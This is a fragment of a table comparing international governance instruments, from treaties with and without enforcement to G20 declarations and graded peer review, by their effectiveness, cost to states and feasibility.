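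| Treaty without enforcement | No measurable effect on average outside trade and finance | Low until it requires a new law | Moderate: one exists, with one ratification by mid-2026 |
| Treaty with enforcement | Better results, from few studies | High: states give up some control | Poor |
| G20 or summit declaration | Weak, except where domestic groups already want the policy | Very low | Good |
| Graded peer review | Good for passing laws, weak for enforcing them | Staff time and embarrassment | Good for published rules, harder for results |
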